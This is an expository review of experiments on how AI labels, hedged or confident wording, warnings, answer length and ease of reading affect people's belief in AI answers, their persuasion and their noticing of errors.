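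Under most such rules, human writing carries no label, so the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label. Gallegos and colleagues make this point about their own results, which show almost no difference between the two. The lower limit of their estimate is a loss of 1.73 points, about 18% of the messages' average effect. A label is therefore unlikely to protect readers much from a well-argued AI text, at least on policies they have no firm opinion about. The evidence that labels protect people is better for images, where labels reduced belief by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation.

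The studies of vaccination and headlines found that labels can also reduce belief in accurate content. A public health agency could lose some credibility by disclosing that it used AI to draft correct advice, while a propagandist who ignores the law would lose none. If readers come to expect labels on all AI content, they may also mistake unlabelled AI text for human writing. The debates about COVID-19 suggest that this mistake could make a chatbot more persuasive, although the policy experiment found no significant advantage for a human label over no label.

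Labelling may still be useful, because people may want to know that a machine wrote what they are reading even if it doesn't change their opinion of a policy. But a law meant to help readers tell true content from false needs evidence that its label lowers belief in false content more than in true content, and neither the headline study nor the Chinese one found that.

Readers of headlines labelled as AI-generated assume that no person was involved. The AI Act's labelling duty for text covers material published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If publishers label only the text that nobody has reviewed, readers' assumption will often be correct, and the label will give them a better reason for caution than the word "AI" does.

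## How certain the AI sounds

A chatbot can express doubt with hedges, such as "may" and "possibly", or confidence with certainty markers, such as "definitely" and "clearly". It can state its doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."), or give its confidence as a percentage. The company that runs the chatbot can show a general warning beside every answer. An answer with none of these, such as "the bearing has worn out", still sounds fairly sure because it is a flat assertion.

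Phrasing can greatly affect whether people accept an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an AI's answers to trivia questions after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
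| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few judgements, the order of phrases with similar percentages means little, but chance can't explain a gap between 4% and 96%.

Real AI explanations contain both confident and hedged wording. When Park and colleagues had six AI models explain moral judgements about scenes in pictures, roughly 35% to 50% of the explanations contained certainty markers and 24% to 48% contained hedges.

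Confident wording may affect both a reader's opinion and whether she notices errors. Suppose a chatbot advises replacing a washing machine that the reader would rather repair. A confident answer might make her less sure of her view, or it might change her mind. It might also make her less likely to notice that the chatbot has looked up the price of the wrong part. An experiment that measures only her opinion could miss that last effect.

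### Moving toward the AI and changing sides

Wu and colleagues measured how far people's ratings moved and whether people changed sides. Their 304 participants rated each statement, either a factual claim or an opinion, from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100, read an AI answer, and rated the statement again. The slider could not be set to 50, so everyone had to take a side.

The less detailed answers gave one source and one fact, and the more detailed ones gave at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. Of the three wordings, the neutral one, called "medium confidence" in the study, had neither hedges nor certainty markers.

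To calculate the two measures, subtract 50 from each rating, so that x is positive for people who accept the statement and negative for those who reject it. Let a be 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. Then

belief shift = a × (x after − x before)

and a belief switch occurs when x changes sign. The table shows three imaginary readers of the statement "A ten-year-old washing machine is worth repairing". The AI argues against it, so a is −1.

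| Reader | Rating before | Rating after | Belief shift | Belief switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 60 | −1 × (10 − 30) = 20 | No |
| Ben | 55 | 45 | −1 × (−5 − 5) = 10 | Yes |
| Cara | 30 | 10 | −1 × (−40 + 20) = 20 | No |

Ann moved twice as far as Ben, but only Ben changed sides. Cara already agreed with the AI and became surer.

In the experiment, neutral answers moved people most.

| Wording | Average belief shift | AI's influence, as people rated it (0–100) | Cases in which people moved away from the AI |
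|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 56.7 | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 63.1 | 17.6% |
| Highly confident | 13.2 | 61.9 | 17.5% |

In the researchers' regression, neutral wording raised the shift by 5.84 points and highly confident wording by 3.42, both relative to hedged wording. Both effects were significant. More detail added 3.72 points.

The results differed for belief switches. Compared with hedged wording, neutral wording multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.1 (log-odds coefficient 0.76), and more detail multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Highly confident answers did not produce significantly more switches than hedged ones.

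Wu and colleagues suggest that people resist an answer that sounds overconfident. The evidence is limited because they compared the neutral and highly confident wordings with the hedged version, but not with each other. For belief shift, the gap between the neutral and highly confident coefficients is 2.4 points, about twice its likely standard error. For switches, the paper gives no coefficient for highly confident answers, so readers can't make the same comparison.

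Highly confident answers may have raised belief shift without producing more switches because they mainly strengthened opinions people already held. Normally, only someone who disagrees with the AI can switch to its side, but belief shift also counts people who already agree with it, and the AI agreed with people's first view in about 57% of cases. A real effect on switches may also have been too small to detect, since a yes-or-no outcome is less sensitive than a slider.

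People moved more on factual claims (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9), and more when their initial view was weak. The AI was always right on the factual claims, and the share of correct answers rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Hedging therefore made people less likely to reach correct answers in this part of the study, which couldn't test whether hedging protects people from wrong AI answers because the AI gave none.

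### Misread answers

People moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases, but some of them had misunderstood it. People who misidentified the AI's side moved away from its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% for those who identified it correctly. Someone who lowers her rating of a claim because she wrongly thinks the AI opposes it is following the AI as she understood it. When the researchers measured movement against the position people thought the AI had taken, the share who moved away fell to 12.2%.

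Misreading doesn't explain why people moved away more often after hedged answers, since they misread all three wordings about equally often. Wu and colleagues suggest that hedges weaken trust in the AI. (Their text gives 45.1% as the share who moved away after highly confident answers, but the counts in their own table imply the 17.5% shown above.)

Some of these people may have taken the hedge at face value. Suppose a woman is 95% sure of a claim, and the AI agrees with her but adds "I cannot provide a definitive answer". If she lowers her rating to 80, the formula records a 15-point move away from the AI, even though she has adopted its doubt. Cases like this may partly explain why the average shift was lower after hedged answers.

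### Confident wording and missed errors

Park and colleagues asked people directly whether they had noticed an error. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description, an AI's verdict on whether the conduct in it was morally acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included a made-up detail. The researchers assigned the tone separately from the errors, so a confident explanation was as likely to be flawed as a hedged one.

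Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The odds of reporting an error were 0.61 times as high with the confident tone as with neutral wording (a log-odds coefficient of −0.49), which would turn an even chance into a 38% chance. The coefficients for agreement (−0.08) and trust (0.00) were close to zero and not significant.

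The evidence for the effect on error reports is moderate. The raw gap between the neutral and confident tones is 6.5 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, but the effect is statistically significant in a model that accounts for the type of error, the verdict and the scene.

The percentages in the table also seem to include explanations without errors, in which 15.5% of people still reported one. A confident tone might make people read less carefully or make them more reluctant to accuse the AI of a mistake. The drop was largest for missing steps, the hardest errors to notice, which fits less careful reading. But each of the 12 combinations of tone and error type had only about 67 people.

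Some people also seem to have reported errors because they objected to the verdict. When an explanation was sound, 27% reported an error if the verdict contradicted the researchers' label for the scene, compared with 4% if it matched.

### Why a measure of agreement can miss the effect

Among people who saw a flawed explanation, those who noticed the error gave an average agreement of 3.30, and those who missed it gave 4.08. Missing an error therefore went with 0.78 points more agreement. If confident wording makes another 6.5% of people miss an error, and missing it causes that whole difference, average agreement rises by only

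0.065 × 0.78 ≈ 0.05 points

on a seven-point scale. To detect such a small change reliably, a study would need roughly 20,000 people per tone. Park and colleagues had about 270, and their data are compatible with anything from a fall in agreement of almost 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.2. A study that measured only agreement would probably have found no effect of tone, even if confident wording had left many more readers unaware of a mistake.

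Agreement is a weak measure here of how carefully people read the explanation. Most people have their own opinion about whether an act is wrong, so they may accept or reject the verdict without needing the explanation.

Increased belief and reduced scrutiny also do harm in different circumstances. Wording that makes people believe the AI more moves them toward its conclusion whether it is right or wrong, while wording that makes them check its message less matters when there is a mistake to find.

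Other features of AI systems can reduce checking without changing agreement or trust. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people the same AI answers to eight medical questions, with different displays of the AI's uncertainty. One display was a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. People who saw it clicked on a source for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they ran fewer web searches. They agreed with the AI about as often (66.9% against 67.4%). The researchers suggest that people used the diagram instead of outside sources to judge reliability. The diagram added some content as well as percentages.

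Questions from the AI can have a similar effect. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Those who first answered two questions about their preferences spent less time reviewing the assistant's recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher. The recommendations followed the preferences people had given, so the content was not held constant, and people may have accepted more of them partly because they fitted better.

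### "I'm not sure, but..."

If confident wording makes people less careful, wording that expresses doubt might make them more careful. *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of this idea, with 404 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right.

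Half of the AI's answers opened with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for another (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so the phrase didn't indicate which ones were wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
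|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI's answers and increased accuracy. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not significant. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't establish that first-person doubt works better. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 70.9% of the doubtful answers and 84.7% of the others, a significant difference. In the first-person group, the difference was smaller (73.4% against 79.5%) and not significant.

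The randomly placed phrase probably made people more accurate by sending them to better sources. People in the first-person group reported using their own web search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others. Searching worked well for these questions, since people without the AI were right 74.2% of the time. The AI was right only half the time, so almost anything that made people rely on the AI less would have helped them.

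The phrase may also have made people more careful in general. In the first-person group, accuracy was about as high for answers without the phrase (73.6%) as for answers with it (75.7%), compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no expressions of doubt. A chance difference between the groups could have contributed.

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people were also less willing to use the system, although the doubt helped them answer correctly. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid this phrasing.

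### Warnings and disclaimers

A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is easy to add, but it applies to every answer, so it can't help readers decide which ones to check.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual one-line disclaimer. They showed 500 American adults the same five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. The comparison group saw only the disclaimer. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of AI systems with an example of a bad answer. Some cards covered general AI risks and others covered risks specific to health. Some people also read about how the systems work and why that creates the risks.

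The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45), and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But the cards did not significantly change people's confidence in deciding when to use AI for health questions (an average of 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without). Explaining how the systems work did not significantly change either result.

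The fuller warnings seem to have told people to be wary without making them feel better able to judge when to be. The effect on confidence may have depended on the reader. People who knew more about AI were more confident with the cards than with the disclaimer, while those who enjoy hard thinking less were less confident with the cards. These findings come from 15 exploratory tests, so some could be due to chance.

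People who learn that AI answers can contain invented facts might make better decisions while feeling less confident in them. The study did not test whether people could pick out bad answers, so it can't show whether the fall in trust helped them. Every group saw a warning, so the study also doesn't show what the one-line disclaimer achieves. The cards gave people new information about AI, so they changed more than the tone.

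### Does doubt help people reject wrong answers?

An AI's expressions of doubt are most useful if they lead people to reject wrong answers and keep accepting right ones. An experiment can test this by measuring how often people accept each kind of answer with and without the doubt. If acceptance of both falls by the same amount, the doubt has only made people more sceptical overall.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars, and asked how many beans or sweets each jar held. People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One version of the advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another highlighted in red or pink the words that the model had given a low probability.

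The next table combines their results with those of the two medical experiments. The figures for Kim and colleagues are approximate because they are calculated from average agreement and accuracy, given that the AI was right half the time. For the jars, accepting advice means moving more than halfway toward it. The experiments measured acceptance in different ways, so only comparisons within an experiment are meaningful.

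| Experiment | Expression of doubt | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None | 95% | 67% | 28 |
| Kim and colleagues | First-person | 98% | 52% | 46 |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonal | 96% | 60% | 36 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | One percentage | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
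| Villavicencio and colleagues | Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | None | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | None | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 21 |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | Highlighted words | 80% | 58% | 22 |

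The first-person doubt tested by Kim and colleagues provides the best evidence that doubt can help people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. The only other significant improvement came from the disclaimer on the logic questions (p = 0.04). This result is less convincing because Bo and colleagues tested three kinds of advice on two tasks with several definitions of acceptance, and the disclaimer did not produce a similar improvement on the jar task.

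Highlighting individual words had inconsistent effects. On the logic questions, it made people accept both correct and wrong advice less often, but only the drop for wrong advice was significant. On the medical questions, it significantly increased overall agreement with the AI. Readers who see a few words highlighted may assume the rest of the answer is safe to trust. The highlights can also mislead because a model may give a word in a correct statement a low probability when a synonym would also fit.

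None of the displays improved accuracy on the medical questions. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty were too low. Showing little uncertainty beside a wrong answer amounts to expressing confidence in it.

Hedging should therefore be more useful the more closely it matches the AI's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and people who can't check them accept 90% of plain answers and 60% of hedged ones. If the chatbot hedges a random half of the right answers and a random half of the wrong ones, people accept 75% of each. If it hedges 15 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, people accept about 84% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. People respond to hedges the same way in both cases, but the hedges help them tell right answers from wrong ones only in the second.

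Even doubt expressed at random can help when people can check the answer, as it did in an experiment where people could search the web for answers to medical questions. Whether it helps depends on whether the other sources are better than the AI, which in that experiment was wrong half the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same phrase would mostly lead people to check correct answers, and some would end up with worse ones.

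## Length with and without added information

A longer answer usually contains more claims, so if it convinces more people, the extra claims may be the reason. Wu and colleagues' more detailed answers also gave more sources, facts and statistics. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to add words without adding content.

Suppose a chatbot's whole case for replacing a washing machine is "The repair would cost half the price of a new machine." The table shows four ways to lengthen it.

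| Addition | Lengthened answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | The repair would cost half the price of a new machine. That is worth bearing in mind with a decision of this kind. |
| Repetition | The repair would cost half the price of a new machine. In other words, you would pay 50% of what a replacement costs. |
| Elaboration | The repair would cost half the price of a new machine. Most of that is labour, because a mechanic has to take out the drum to reach the bearing. |
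| New evidence | The repair would cost half the price of a new machine. Other parts of the same age are also likely to fail soon. |

Padding and repetition leave the content as it was. Elaboration adds claims about the same reason, and new evidence adds another reason.

Repeating a message can do more than make it longer. *Repeated Messages*, a summary of a 1979 experiment by Cacioppo and Petty, reports that people's negative thoughts about a message decreased with some repetition, then increased with more. The suggested explanation is that some repetition gives people another chance to think about the arguments, while too much bores or irritates them.

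### Longer explanations and confidence in AI answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in an AI's answer. Across their two main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from one of three language models, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

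In one experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. In the other, 179 people saw nine versions that combined three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest explanations, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

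| Comparison | Finding | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat sure" against "not sure" | More confidence in the answer | Over 100 |
| "Sure" against "somewhat sure" | More confidence in the answer | Over 100 |
| Short explanation against none | More confidence in the answer | Over 100 |
| Long explanation against short | More confidence in the answer | 25 |
| Long explanation against none | No better at telling right answers from wrong | 0.23 |

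Someone who starts out thinking it's as likely as not that long and short explanations differ in their effect should be about 96% sure that they do after seeing a Bayes factor of 25. A Bayes factor below 1 favours no difference. The 0.23 in the last row is only moderate evidence that long explanations don't change how well people tell right answers from wrong, and would leave the same person about 81% sure of it.

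To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated how often a person was more confident in the right answer. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Long explanations could not help much under this design. Each question appeared about equally often with each wording, so "I am sure" was no more common with right answers than with wrong ones. People still responded strongly to the wording, which would have pulled their scores toward 0.5 at every length.

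Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. That is possible, but the longer explanations also contained more content. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the long confident version explained conservation of momentum and ruled out two of the other options, while the short one did neither. The hedged versions also differed in content, because the researchers had asked the model to explain why it was unsure, and one of them ended with a different answer.

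Participants may therefore have read the extra physics and found it plausible, but been unable to check it. They knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the AI on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

Goldberg and colleagues' study of peer reviews, cited by Steyvers and colleagues, came closer to testing padding. People rated longer reviews as more persuasive and informative even when the information stayed the same, but these ratings don't show that the reviews changed anyone's attitude.

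### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers are a measure of its internal confidence, but users don't normally see them. Steyvers and colleagues compared this measure with people's confidence in two ways.

The calibration gap concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. If someone gives a 70% chance of being right to a large set of answers, about 70% of them should be right. To calculate the error, the researchers sorted the judgements into ranges of confidence and averaged the mismatch:

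calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of judgements in range m and N is the total. Suppose a woman is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 20 are right. Her error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the model's.

The discrimination gap is the difference between people's and the model's scores, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The table shows both measures.

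| Measure | Model | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

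The last column shows the estimated effect of having a model write "I am not sure" when its internal confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. Matching the wording to confidence in this way closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap and reduced the calibration error for all three models.

These figures come from a simulation in which the researchers reused the ratings of the nine versions, keeping only those where the wording matched the model's confidence. They chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the estimates somewhat optimistic. For GPT-3.5, though, the average result across all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result with default explanations.

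Matched wording helped people better judge when the AI was likely to be wrong, but it did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

### Tests with newer models

The three models date from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the gaps may be a different size now.

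Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an explanation. They planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers. People rejected an estimated 54% of the wrong answers when the explanation was of medium length, compared with 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. Each question seems to have had an explanation of only one length. With seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, one or two easy questions could have produced the higher rate at medium length.

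In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of an AI assistant's answers did not predict how much the assistant persuaded people (standardised coefficient 0.06, p = 0.38). But length varied with the features the experiment tested, so the analysis can't separate the effect of length from the effects of those features.

### Limiting an AI to human length

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that long AI messages persuade because of the information in them. AI models and human experts held text conversations with people in Britain about ten policies. The experts included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI changed attitudes more than the debaters did, and its messages were much longer, averaging 294 words to their 54.

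To try to close the gap, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Attitude change, in points relative to the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | |
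| Limited AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 |

The limited AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It still changed attitudes considerably. The unrestricted AI moved people about 14 points more than a conversation on a non-political topic did, and the limits removed about 30% of that effect.

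The limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in attitude change. In a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, the opposite of what one would expect if people responded mainly to length.

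However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because no group received the same claims in fewer words. The limits reduced words, claims and speed together. The researchers also did not assign the number of claims at random, so conversations with more claims may have differed in other ways. Speed may have its own effect too. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people found an AI's replies more thoughtful after 9 to 20 seconds than after 2.

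One comparison does not fit the explanation based on the number of claims well. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made roughly 4.6 afterwards. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were, so something besides the number of claims must have helped the debaters.

It is also unclear how the claims persuaded people. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that suits the person, or that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In that last case, the amount of information would itself be a cue.

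Dual-process theories predict that attitudes based on cues fade faster than attitudes based on arguments. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect doesn't seem to have faded faster, which is weak evidence against the idea that it depended more on cues.

### The number of arguments

Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments acts as a cue in a 1984 experiment that Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) describe in *"Top 10" reasons*. Students read either three strong arguments or nine specious ones for introducing a comprehensive exam at their university. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. One specious argument was that requiring the exam for graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

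The three strong arguments were more persuasive than the nine specious ones among students who expected the exam the following year, but less persuasive among those who expected it in ten years. The latter group seem to have noticed how many arguments there were without examining them closely.

Extra arguments can help persuade involved readers if the arguments are good. In one of Chaiken's experiments, people who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. But a 1987 experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, found no significant difference between three arguments of moderate quality and nine, regardless of how involved the readers were.

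Extra arguments can also reduce persuasion. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either a health agency's ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. The smokers' inclination to quit averaged 3.90 out of 7 after ten reasons and 5.36 after two. In a similar test, 107 students also had weaker intentions to vote after ten reasons than after three. Both samples were small. The researchers think readers average the strength of the reasons instead of adding it up, so a weak reason like "better smelling clothes" dilutes a strong one like the risk of a heart attack.

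### Padding and attitude change

All these experiments changed the content along with the length. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) came closer to isolating length. In it, 120 students read an interview with a graduate student who opposed environmental preservation. His three arguments averaged about 160 words each in the long version and about half that in the short one. The long version was wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest rated the two versions as similarly strong.

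The researchers had already counted the facts about preservation and the relevant actions of their own that each student could list. Among students who listed the fewest, the long arguments changed opinions by about 1.5 points more than the short ones on a 15-point scale. Among the others, the difference was 0.2 points or less. Yet overall, students rated the speaker as more expert when his arguments were long.

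This pattern fits dual-process theories, in which people who can't judge the arguments rely on the rule that length equals strength. But the evidence is weak. The effect of length did not differ significantly between the knowledge groups (p < 0.17). The group with the least knowledge had only 39 students, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The long versions also added detail, so they contained some elaboration as well as padding.

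A decisive test would need at least three versions of each message: a short one, a padded one, and one that adds new evidence in as many words as the padding. Comparing the padded version with the short one would measure the effect of length, and comparing it with the third would measure the effect of information at equal length. Annotators would have to confirm the padding added no claims. A memory test could show whether padding changed how much of the original content people took in.

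The experiment would also have to use many messages and record beforehand how much people know about each topic. Testing whether an effect of 0.1 standard deviations depends on that knowledge would take about 12,600 people for the short and padded versions alone, or fewer if the researchers also measured attitudes before the message. They would need an equivalence test to conclude that padding makes little difference.

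## Polish, jargon and ease of reading

Two answers of the same length can make the same claims but differ in how easy they are to read. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) defines it as a subjective experience. It can come from several sources.

| Source of ease | Harder to read | Easier to read |
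|---|---|---|
| Visual legibility | "The drum bearing has worn out" in yellow on white | The same sentence in dark blue on white |
| Repetition | The sentence on a first reading | The sentence on a third reading |
| Simple wording | "The component has undergone age-related deterioration." | "The part has worn out with age." |
| Polished prose | "There's a noise and it's the bearing, the drum one, that's worn." | "The noise comes from a worn drum bearing." |

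Changing the text's colour leaves every word in place, so it is the cleanest way to test the effect of ease of reading. Repeating a message also keeps the words the same, but it gives people a second chance to think about them. Rewording or polishing a message can change its claims and what readers infer about the writer.

How easy a message is to read depends on the reader's knowledge and native language as well as on the text (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021). A mechanic may therefore find the first description of the worn part as easy as the second. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) argue that a claim should seem truer when it uses words that often appear together.

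### Why easy statements can seem true

According to Reber and Unkelbach, people learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. They do so because most statements they come across are true, and a statement is easier to read if they have seen it before or if it fits with other things they have read. But people can't easily tell where the feeling of ease comes from, so a readable text colour may have the same effect as familiarity.

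A 2007 experiment by Unkelbach supports this account. People practised on statements whose truth they knew, such as "A day has 24 hours". One group always saw true statements in high contrast and false ones in low contrast, and the other group saw the reverse. Everyone then judged statements whose truth they were unlikely to know. Each group more often believed statements shown in the contrast it had learned to associate with truth. People who had learned to associate high contrast with falsehood also became more doubtful of statements they had seen before, although repetition had played no part in the training.

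In the best-known test of legibility, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in colors that were easy to see on the white screen (blue or red), and others in colors that were harder to see (green, yellow or light blue). Students judged the easy-to-see statements true significantly more often than chance, and the harder-to-see ones about as often as chance.

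The effect was small, at about d = 0.13, and may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments based on an earlier study in which a sudden switch to high contrast had made statements seem truer. People read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often, even after a sudden switch. After combining their results with those of published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

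Repetition has a larger and better-established effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44), after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. But *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues) found no such effect when people focused on accuracy.

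The results on repetition do not clearly support fluency, because Ye and colleagues describe another explanation, in which repeating a statement strengthens the connections in memory between the things it mentions. People would then believe the statement because it fits better with what they remember, and the feeling of ease might be only a by-product. The gap between repetition and colour contrast also does not show that one kind of ease matters more than another. As a reviewer wrote in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the meta-analysis, that comparison would require both methods to make reading easier by the same amount.

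Experiments on wording are harder to interpret. Reber and Unkelbach cite a study in which people judged "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". The rhyme makes the first version easier to process, but "conjointly" is also a rare and slightly comical word, which could have affected the judgments too.

### Whether ease is a good guide to truth

Relying on ease could be reasonable if easy statements are usually true. Reber and Unkelbach calculate how often someone would be right about the easy statements she meets:

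accuracy = t × j + (1 − t) × (1 − j)

Here t is the proportion of easy statements that are true, and j is the proportion she judges to be true. In one experiment, students judged 58.7% of repeated statements true, so j is about 0.6. If t is 0.9, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. With j at 0.6, she does better than guessing, which is 50% accurate, whenever most of the easy statements are true.

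But the good result in this calculation comes from the high proportion of true statements. Someone who ignored ease and judged every statement true would be right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy, so it does not show that ease helps people tell them apart.

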